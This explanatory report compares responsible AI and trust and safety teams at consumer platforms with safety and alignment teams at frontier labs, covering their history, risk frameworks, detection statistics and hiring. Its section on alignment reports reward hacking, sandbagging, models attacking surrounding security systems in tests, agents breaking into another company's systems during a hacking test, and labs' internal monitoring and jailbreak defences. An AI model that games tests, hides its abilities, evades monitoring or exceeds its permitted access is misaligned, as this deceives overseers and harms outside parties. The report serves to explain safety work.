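# Responsible AI Teams at Consumer Platforms and Safety Teams at Frontier Labs

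## What are these two kinds of team, and where did they come from?

Responsible AI teams and AI safety teams work inside technology companies to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Most responsible AI teams are at consumer platforms, companies whose main business is a service for the public, such as a social network, marketplace, streaming service or travel site. They review the company's AI products for unfairness, privacy loss, deception and unsafe output. Most AI safety teams are at frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These teams are especially concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI.

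It is easier to tell these teams apart by their work than by their job titles. A "safety" specialist at a marketplace may spend the week taking down fake listings, while someone with the same title at a lab tests whether a model can copy itself to a new server.

### Four kinds of work

Trust and safety is the function that writes a service's rules on abuse, detects violations and enforces the rules. Practitioners define its scope differently, and the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) gives three definitions in current use. The first is an umbrella term for the teams that protect users from harmful experiences. The second is the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt each other, "often using products the way they are designed to work". The third is the management of "content- and conduct-related risks", a phrase also used in a published standard, BSI's *Information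 technology – The safe framework*. The second definition is probably the most informative for an outsider, because a trust and safety investigator can assume that the software works, and asks who is misusing it and how.

Responsible AI work starts from the product. A face-recognition system can fail on people with darker skin, or a hiring tool can rank women lower, even when nobody is misusing it. The responsible AI team looks for these faults before launch and tries to get someone to fix them.

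Alignment is the research problem of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, including when models become more capable than people. That last condition separates alignment from ordinary quality control. Developers train today's models partly by having people judge the answers. OpenAI (2023), the lab behind ChatGPT, argued in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain that such methods will stop working once models are much smarter than their judges, because the judges will no longer be able to tell good behaviour from bad.

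Safeguards work means detecting and blocking misuse of a lab's own models. Much of it would be familiar to a moderator at a social network, including usage rules, automatic filters, investigations and account bans. But the range of abuse is wider, and the same team may deal with both sexual images and questions about nerve agents.

### Who builds the model and who uses it

A developer trains a model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own product or operations, whether or not it trained the model. A downstream developer adapts another company's model, for example by training it further or building software around it. One company can be all three at once. A travel site that rents access to a lab's model for its help desk is a deployer. If its engineers also train the model further on old customer conversations, the site is also a downstream developer. A lab that runs its own chatbot is both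 a developer and a deployer.

With those terms, the companies fall into three rough groups.

- Platforms that mostly use other companies' models. Airbnb, Booking.com and Spotify build plenty of machine learning of their own for search and recommendations, but for general-purpose language models they rely largely on outside suppliers.
- Platforms that also train frontier models: Google, Meta and Microsoft.
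- Labs that acquired a mass consumer product. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic followed with Claude.

Microsoft fits its group least well, since it trains its own models and also sells products that run on OpenAI's. In 2023 the two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to OpenAI, the board had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain capability level. GPT-4 was the first model the board considered.

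Teams are grouped here by function because comparing whole companies, or judging whether platforms or labs are more responsible, would mix different kinds of work. Google employs people who review products for fairness, people who police YouTube and, at Google DeepMind, people who research alignment. Anthropic began as a research lab and now bans accounts for fraud, as any marketplace does. Grouping by function makes it possible to compare what it takes to review a product for unfairness with what it takes to test a model for knowledge of weapons, at any company.

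### From moderation and fairness to responsible AI

Trust and safety developed alongside the commercial web. *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from TSPA, the field's professional association, identifies the early problems as manipulation of search rankings, click fraud in advertising, and harmful goods or fake listings on eBay and Amazon. Social networks came later and multiplied the amount of material that strangers could show each other.

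The motive was commercial as well. Early enthusiasts had expected online communities to govern themselves. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, follows eBay from 1995 to 2007 and argues that central control of users' conduct emerged to bring the site into line with corporate pressures as it outgrew its start-up years. This helps explain why a platform's executives rarely need persuading that trust and safety should exist in some form, since a marketplace loses buyers if they get cheated.

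Algorithmic fairness, by contrast, came mostly from academic computer science, law and journalism. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software for predicting reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Two years later the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Both findings were about products on sale, and companies had to respond to them.

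The companies responded with principles, committees and then teams. Microsoft set up an advisory committee on AI ethics in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Google published its AI principles in 2018 and had a research group on ethical AI, which Gebru helped to lead. Facebook built a responsible AI team around the same time, and by 2021 Twitter had a group working on the ethics, transparency and accountability of its machine learning.

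At the platforms, fairness research soon overlapped with the older work of trust and safety. By the late 2010s, software did much of the moderation, and that software had biases. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate-speech detectors were more likely to flag posts in African American English as offensive. Fairness researchers now had moderation tools to audit, so the responsible AI teams of about 2016 to 2021 focused on ranking, face recognition, advertising and moderation. They paid little attention to chatbots, and their work didn't require an opinion about machines smarter than people.

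### From alignment research to the lab teams

The alignment lineage began with that question. Philosophers and a small circle of independent researchers discussed it for years before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned it into a list of engineering problems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that its instructions don't mention.

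Paul Christiano led OpenAI's early alignment effort from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which output a person would prefer. Researchers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method appealed to alignment researchers because nobody has to write the goal down. For example, people can help train a model to write good summaries by recognising them, even if they can't define what makes a summary good.

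Labs also found they could use this method to make chatbots, by training raw text predictors to follow instructions. The same kind of training could teach a chatbot to refuse some instructions. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious requests about hacking. OpenAI was now using a technique from alignment research for content moderation, training the model not to write harmful text that moderators would otherwise have to take down.

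In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, with safety research as its stated purpose. Christiano left the same year and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. OpenAI later gave the centre early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could gather resources and replicate on its own. Early versions were ineffective at this in preliminary experiments. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had alignment teams, and two of the three were about to have millions of ordinary customers, who would use their products in all sorts of ways.

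### OpenAI divides the work, 2023

OpenAI hired from the consumer platforms for its customer-facing safety work. *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how the company's first head of trust and safety started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He joined Facebook's original team of moderators, wrote its first systematic content policies, and later built the community policy team at Airbnb. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he worked for OpenAI as a consultant, and he took over trust and safety in February 2022, NDTV reported.

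His team had to keep disinformation, hate speech and similar material out of the output of OpenAI's models and the products built on them, according to The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*. In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, Sahar Massachi, co-founder of that association of platform workers, recounts an interview with Willner and the OpenAI researcher Todor Markov. They discussed tasks such as keeping penises out of the image generator DALL-E on its launch day. Massachi concluded that the two were plainly in the same trade as moderators elsewhere, and that OpenAI's alignment researchers were too, since alignment is also about structure, trade-offs and incentives. That description fits training a chatbot to behave, but it is a looser fit for the long-range problem, where the adversary may be the model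 and not the user.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work on the long-range problem. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead it, and OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that, according to a post by Leike, most of the existing alignment team joined.

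Willner stepped down later the same month. He said the job had become hard to combine with young children, and he stayed on as a policy adviser, as TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* reported. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the team while OpenAI looked for a successor with technical skills, according to The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*.

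By August the company also had a head of safety systems, Lilian Weng. That month OpenAI was promoting GPT-4 as a substitute for human moderators, and The Verge quoted Weng as hoping that more companies would run their trust and safety operations that way. So another part of OpenAI was already working on moderation while Willner's post was vacant.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to track and forecast catastrophic risks, led by Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its statement for the British summit, published the same day, OpenAI described Preparedness as new, and Safety Systems and Superalignment as already under way. It did not mention a trust and safety team.

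In December The Information reported that OpenAI had quietly given up its search for a new head of trust and safety in the weeks after its board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive in November. A brief summarized the news under the headline *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023).

The headline simplifies what happened. Superalignment grew out of the alignment team and existed before Willner left. Preparedness took on dangers such as biological weapons, which are well outside the mandate The Information described. Only Safety Systems had a remit much like the old one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* describes it as looking after current products such as GPT-4, and it presumably took over most of the daily moderation work. By the end of 2023, OpenAI no longer had a trust and safety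 department with its own head, and had placed that department's subject matter alongside two teams from the other lineage.

Madry (2023), in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk that December, explained the arrangement as a spectrum.

| Team | In public view from | Head in 2023 | What it worries about, in Madry's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | August 2023 | Lilian Weng | Bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems |
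| Preparedness | October 2023 | Aleksander Madry | Bad people doing bad things with AI, and how that changes over time |
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Bad AIs doing bad things to people |

Two of the rows, Safety Systems and Preparedness, involve bad people, but the teams differed in the severity and timing of the risks they handled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which Madry's team maintained, covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people. Safety Systems dealt with products already in use, while Preparedness was to test unreleased models and forecast what later ones might make possible.

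Disinformation is a subject that both kinds of team could work on. It had been trust and safety's responsibility, but the framework includes it as "persuasion", one of four tracked categories alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model rates "medium" in this category if its writing is about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and "high" if it could sway people as a country-wide agent of change would. Safety Systems handles requests to ChatGPT for fake news stories, while Preparedness was responsible for assessing whether the next model could change the outcome of an election. When OpenAI held a public contest to identify overlooked catastrophic risks, roughly 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, according to its *Frontier risk and preparedness*.

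The teams were also supposed to work together. Under the framework, Preparedness was to collect proposed protections from Safety Systems, Superalignment, security and policy research. OpenAI (2024) described its work against abuse in the 2024 elections as a joint effort of safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy staff.

OpenAI has since reorganized its safety teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and denied in August 2026 that it had disbanded Preparedness. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that during the court fight between Elon Musk and Altman, OpenAI director Zico Kolter listed the company's safety groups at the time: safety systems, preparedness, alignment, a model policy team that writes the rules for how models should behave, and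 other teams that focus on investigations.

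## What is each team asked to prevent, and how does it work?

Responsible AI and trust and safety teams mostly work to reduce harms that are frequent and usually small. A lab's catastrophic-risk team works to prevent a handful of disasters, most of which have not happened yet. A platform team with thousands of real violations a week can count them. Without real incidents to count, a catastrophic-risk team has to build tests and argue from the results.

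### The platform cycle

A travel company adding an AI assistant for bookings and refunds to its app, for example, first needs two written rulebooks. Trust and safety writes one for users, covering problems such as scams and threats, and the responsible AI team writes one for the company's own engineers. Microsoft's rulebook for engineers is its Responsible AI Standard. The company rebuilt it over the past year so that its requirements apply consistently to models, platform services and finished applications, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft also has a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for consumer chatbots, which includes protections for conversations about self-harm.

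The next step is an impact assessment, in which the product team writes down who will use the assistant, what it can do on its own and who could get hurt if it goes wrong. An assistant that only answers questions about baggage needs little scrutiny, while one that can cancel a booking needs more. Microsoft puts its more consequential cases through a "Sensitive Uses" review. It supported more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 30% concerned agentic AI, which carries out tasks with tools instead of just replying. In the same twelve months, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. At about ten every working day, reviewers can't debate the ethics of each one from scratch, so they need standard requirements and a shared testing platform.

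Tests then check the product against the rules. A fairness test compares results between groups of people. In an invented example, the assistant explains cancellation terms correctly in 96% of English chats but 88% of Portuguese ones. The average could look fine while Portuguese-speaking customers lose money because of wrong answers. For a content test, staff run a fixed set of prompts and count the answers that break policy. Google (2025) distinguishes such evaluations, which mainly cover known risks, from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find problems nobody has listed. The distinction appears in Google's report on its AI practices, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body.

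Google releases products in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users. It does more testing before opening a product to users under 18. After launch, it repeats old tests to see whether an update has broken something, and checks whether a fault found in one product also appears in others.

After launch, the team needs to detect violations, and the right tool depends on the harm. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026), a study based on workshops with 43 specialists, describes the usual methods. To find known images of child sexual abuse, platforms compute a digital fingerprint of each upload, called a hash, and compare it with a shared list. They detect terrorist propaganda in a similar way, using a shared database that held over 2.3 million hashes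 in early 2024. Hate speech varies too much for hashing, so platforms rely on user reports and on classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of content. To detect scams, they assess the account as well as the message. Hashing works because the same images circulate repeatedly, so image generators make it less effective by producing new ones. Nearly every conversation with a chat assistant is new, so detection there has to rely mostly on classifiers.

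Classifiers make mistakes, so people review some of what they flag, and users need a way to object. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's content, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and to involve people in deciding those complaints. Appeals also help the team find faults, because if reviewers keep reversing the same kind of decision, the rule or the classifier is probably wrong. A chatbot's refusal to answer fits this system less well, since the company hasn't removed anything the user posted.

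Finally, the company can publish how often violations occur. In 2021 YouTube began reporting a "violative view rate", which uses random samples to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Its first figure, for the last quarter of 2020, was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. This rate is more informative than a count of removals, which rises both when abuse gets worse and when detection gets better. Microsoft's count of 2,500 reviews has a similar weakness, because it measures how much checking the company does rather than how often its products fail.

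### The frontier cycle

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published some version of one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an evaluation group. METR found that the policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

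The work starts with a threat model, an account of how a disaster could come about. It covers who would cause the disaster, what stops them today and which missing piece an AI model could supply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five conditions that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that follow the capability.
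- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people could not already do it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm arrives at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

These conditions exclude most of the cases a platform team handles. Fake holiday rentals, for example, are a plausible and measurable harm, but they existed long before chatbots and rarely cause deaths.

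Capability tests assess what a model could do without protections. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run these tests on a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. They try to give the model suitable tools, supporting software and computing time, since attackers and later product teams will do the same. A platform's launch test instead checks the product as customers will use it, including its filters.

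Staff compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protections. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. Google adds an "alert threshold" to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

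Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers novel ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in positions where they could carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic can declare it crossed if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

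Once a model crosses a threshold, the lab has to put safeguards in place. OpenAI requires them before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, because a dangerous model can do damage before any customer sees it. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which is still online (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers against weapons-related misuse: access controls, real-time filters on questions and answers, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the model's restrictions. Labs also have to secure a model's weights (its trained parameters), because anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's filters.

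The cycle ends with a written risk report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its threat models, test results and protections, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and can object if the public version is misleading. A system card, by contrast, comes out with a particular model and describes its tests, known risks and protections. OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Under it, staff record why they consider a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

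*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next threshold. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard if other labs don't. It argues that if careful labs stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but because crossing a threshold no longer brings an automatic pause, the quality of the risk report matters more.

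OpenAI went through much of this sequence in public in August 2026. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, before reaching a firm conclusion. Astra, an unreleased model, had done well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for hacking, and the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Its staff then tested Astra on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra turned flaws into working attacks far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI released the model two days later with extra protections.

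A separate incident, in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems, caused part of the delay. But the Critical rating depended on what Astra could do, and no customer had yet used the model.

### Where the lists of harms overlap

Because Microsoft and Google also train models, their general reports include some dangers that a travel site would leave to its supplier.

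| Document | Harms it lists |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 transparency report | Fraud and scams, impersonation, deepfakes, self-harm, emotional dependency, misplaced trust in AI, risks to children, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Google, 2025 report | Privacy and security failures, content of unclear origin, unexplainable results, child safety, persuasion, hacking, models that spread by themselves |
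| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
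| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

The labs also work on child safety, self-harm and fraud every day, but Anthropic and OpenAI handle them largely outside these frameworks. Anthropic addresses concerns short of catastrophe through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the kind of rate that platforms publish. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the Astra launch, covers hacking and misaligned behaviour on the same page as fraud, the planning of violent attacks and limits for users under 18. Google tests its frontier models both for harms to children and for the ability to spread by themselves.

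Some companies draw the boundary elsewhere. METR found that the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation, and that the chipmaker NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale.

Persuasion has moved back and forth across the boundary between the two teams' work. OpenAI tracked it as a catastrophic risk in 2023. Since 2025, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company has handled it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, whose four categories match those in the EU's code of practice. Even there, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release, as a platform team would do, may suit the problem better than testing before release.

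The severity threshold also varies, even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties, while its legal framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

These frameworks are poorly suited to harms that develop slowly. Emotional dependency on chatbots could affect a very large number of people, but because it builds up gradually, OpenAI's fifth condition would probably exclude it unless the damage proved impossible to remedy. If responsible AI teams don't study it, the frontier labs' safety process is unlikely to cover it.

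### What alignment research adds

Platform teams use filters to block bad answers, and frontier teams test what a model can do and add safeguards around those abilities. The filters and tests don't change what the model tends to do. Alignment researchers try to change those tendencies, mostly during training, and develop ways to tell whether the training has worked.

Training rewards whatever the grader can see, so a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists several remedies, including grading models that are better at noticing unsafe behaviour and training that makes models more honest about their actions and limitations.

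A model's inclinations can differ sharply from its capabilities, as an OpenAI test of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Researchers took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did, even though it was the better hacker. A capability score alone would have wrongly suggested that Astra was more likely to attack.

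Alignment researchers also have to ask whether they can trust their tests. A model might deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Moderators don't have quite this problem. A scammer may hide from them, but a scam message doesn't change when a moderator opens it. Anthropic plans to use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments, and to have red teams challenge its auditing methods.

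The results have a place in the frontier cycle. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach its threshold for misaligned AI make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Researchers still have to find methods that could support this argument.

In the meantime, labs monitor their models much like platforms moderate content. OpenAI runs detectors on a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

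### One violation in 10,000, and none in 500

A calculation with invented figures shows why a platform team can be content with a low violation rate while a lab team remains uneasy about a test that finds no problems.

The travel app's assistant handles 5 million chats a day, and 1 in 10,000 breaks the rules, for instance by helping someone write a fake listing. That makes 500 violations a day. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chats.

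| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats that break the rules | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless chats | about 5,000 | about 4,994,500 | 4,999,500 |

Only about 1 flag in 12 is a real violation. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many harmless chats that a tiny error rate produces thousands of false alarms. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing a day's flags takes about 180 hours, which would require 23 people working eight-hour shifts.

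The team could set the detector to flag fewer chats. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.01% of harmless chats but catches only 70% of violations. Reviewers then see 350 real cases and about 500 false ones, and the detector misses 150 violations. The shorter queue is probably worth those misses when the violations are rude answers, but it isn't when they are threats against guests.

The detector's records don't include the violations it missed, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of all chats. If they find 10 violations in a sample of 100,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000. That estimate is rough, but it would show a serious deterioration, and reviewers can draw a new sample from the next day's 5 million chats.

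With the original setting, 50 violations a day go undetected, or 1 chat in 100,000. A platform team can defend that figure if each failure does limited damage and the company can refund the customer or remove the listing. The team can also use the failures it finds to improve the detector. The team would not accept the same rate for child sexual abuse material, which was illegal in all but ten countries as of 2023, according to Kelley and colleagues. For most other violations, a low and stable rate of misses means the system is working.

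Suppose testers at a lab make 500 attempts to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses every time. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the model fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of 500 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^500. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 0.6%. When there are no failures, the rule of three approximates this bound as three divided by the number of trials.

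So the test can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 1 in 167, which is 60 times the travel assistant's violation rate before any detection. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

Attackers can also try more than once. A model that fails 0.6% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through the lab's 500 trials without failing, but someone who makes 500 similar attempts against it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. One more successful fake listing leads to one more refund, while a single successful attempt to get help with a weapon could be enough for a catastrophe.

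A bigger test helps only if the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers. Attackers look for approaches that nobody has tried, and a new jailbreak might work most of the time on a model that refused every request in the test. The travel app's reviewers avoid this problem because they read a random sample of what customers wrote. A lab has no comparable sample of successful attempts to build a weapon.

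Tests of ability have a similar limit. A model may fail at a dangerous task because testers gave it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated research, but said that confirming this was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Despite that judgment, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk. OpenAI likewise added monitoring to Astra's tool-using work for customers, although the model had a clean record in the hacking test.

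A lab can't be certain that a release is safe, so its staff eventually argue that the tests, filters, access limits and security together leave an acceptable risk. Whoever holds the authority then accepts or rejects that argument. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. It also lets staff consider rival products, because releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. The travel app can't use that argument, because it is responsible for its 50 undetected violations however badly a competitor's assistant behaves.

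## Whom do the teams hire, and how large are they?

The labs compete with the platforms for many of the same people and usually offer more money. They advertise for engineers who have fought spam and fraud, and for analysts who know about child safety or scams. They also look for weapons specialists and for researchers who study how future models might go wrong.

This comparison draws on about twenty job postings from 2025 and 2026, roughly half of them from consumer platforms. The sample is only illustrative because most of the postings come from Pinterest, OpenAI and Anthropic, none come from Google DeepMind, and several are copies on job boards. The advertised job may also differ from the work the person does once hired.

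### What the platforms advertise

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has AI safety jobs in two departments. Its responsible AI team belongs to an applied machine-learning group that, according to the company, aims mainly to affect business metrics directly. The job posting for *Sr. Machine Learning Engineer, Responsible AI* requires a master's degree or doctorate and at least four years' work on large products that use machine learning. The engineer would look for bias across the company's systems, test generative AI products and train models to behave safely. The team has built tools that let users refine their searches by skin tone, hair pattern and body type.

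Pinterest's *Senior Data Scientist, Responsible AI* describes a job closer to the red-teaming that labs do. The data scientist would automate attacks on products such as Pinterest's AI assistant, some in a single message and some over a whole conversation. Software, including language models, would score the answers, and near misses would guide the next round of attacks. Someone who tests a lab's model for weapons knowledge would recognise most of this method, but the harms are different. Pinterest lists policy breaches, bias and "representational harms", meaning demeaning or distorted portrayals of groups of people.

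The other department is trust and safety. Pinterest's *Staff Product Manager* job requires at least seven years in product management. The manager would turn policies on subjects like self-harm, misinformation and body image into requirements that engineers can implement, and would also look out for the mental health of the people who review harmful content.

The music service Spotify has advertised for a *Staff Machine Learning Engineer* to join the team that builds its content moderation systems. The team's work grows whenever the company adds a feature that people can misuse, such as messaging or comments. Another Spotify job, *Transparency Report Senior Specialist, Market Responsibility*, is more closely tied to regulation. Spotify wants someone with at least four years' experience in moderation, policy or a similar field, and knowledge of the online safety laws of places such as the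 European Union, Britain and India. Etsy, the craft marketplace, has also advertised for engineers to work on content moderation, as has the games company Sony in PlayStation's *Senior to Mid-level Machine Learning Engineer*.

Some platforms now use the word "alignment". Pinterest wants its generative models to be "aligned with Pinterest's vision and policies". The team described in LinkedIn's job listing *Staff AI Engineer, AI Privacy Specialist* trains language models to fit LinkedIn's principles on matters such as privacy, fairness and made-up answers. In both cases alignment means getting a current model to follow the company's rules, which is only part of what an alignment researcher at a lab works on.

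The three Pinterest postings and the two from Spotify don't mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control over AI. Pinterest's product manager would have to anticipate new dangers from synthetic media and AI agents, but only those that could arise on Pinterest, where a biological attack is unlikely to start.

### Trust and safety jobs inside the labs

Anthropic accurately labels one of its teams "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Its job posting *Software Engineer, Safeguards* asks for at least five years in software engineering, preferably with a focus on "integrity, spam, fraud, or abuse detection". Integrity is another name for trust and safety work. The engineer would build systems that detect abuse, give analysts dashboards for reviewing suspicious cases, and go through users' reports of bad content or accounts. An engineer at Etsy would find this work familiar, but would be less familiar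 with the duty to pass patterns of abuse to Anthropic's researchers so that they can train models to resist them. A platform that rents its model from a lab is much less able to train it this way.

Inference Jobs' *Safeguards (Trust & Safety) Jobs*, a job-board page from July 2026, lists separate Anthropic analyst posts for child safety, fraud and scams, ban evasion, stolen accounts and age-appropriate design, as a large social network might. It also lists posts for biological harms, chemical and explosives harms, and radiological and nuclear harms. The advertised pay for the nuclear analyst is the same as for the child safety and fraud analysts, $245,000 to $285,000, so working on a potential catastrophe doesn't seem to earn a premium at this level. The analyst for access controls and identity would earn more than any of them, at $285,000 to $330,000.

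Labs need weapons specialists because, while most people can learn to spot a fake listing, it takes a chemist to judge whether a question about a solvent is homework or the missing step in making a nerve agent. In March 2026, Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* described a policy job at Anthropic for someone who would design and monitor the limits on answers about chemical weapons and explosives, and respond to warning signs. OpenAI was meanwhile hiring researchers and a threat modeller for its Preparedness team. In these advertisements, at least, Anthropic wanted expertise for handling live cases, while OpenAI wanted people to forecast and evaluate the dangers.

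OpenAI also recruits from the field of platform trust and safety. For its *Product Manager, Safety Measurement* role, it seeks someone with at least six years' experience in product management or a related role, and expertise in AI safety, trust and safety, integrity or a similar field. Training in statistics or economics would help, as would curiosity about psychology or philosophy. The manager would decide how OpenAI measures harm in its products and present the company's main safety metric, which resembles the work behind YouTube's violative view rate. Inference Jobs also lists an opening at OpenAI for a trust and safety analyst who would work on advertising.

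### Research posts at the labs

OpenAI's research postings mostly concern future harms. Its posting *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes the Preparedness team's job as keeping protections on track against "extreme threats that might arise in the future". Preparedness covers both misuse and misalignment. A separate team concentrates on misalignment, and the 2025 posting *Senior Researcher* describes its task as understanding the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, "far in advance of when they can pose harm".

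OpenAI looks mainly for scientists to do alignment research. Its *Researcher* posting, as copied on a job board, calls for a doctorate or equivalent research experience in computer science, computational science, data science, cognitive science or a similar field. Candidates also need to be good at building large machine-learning systems and to understand existing alignment methods in depth.

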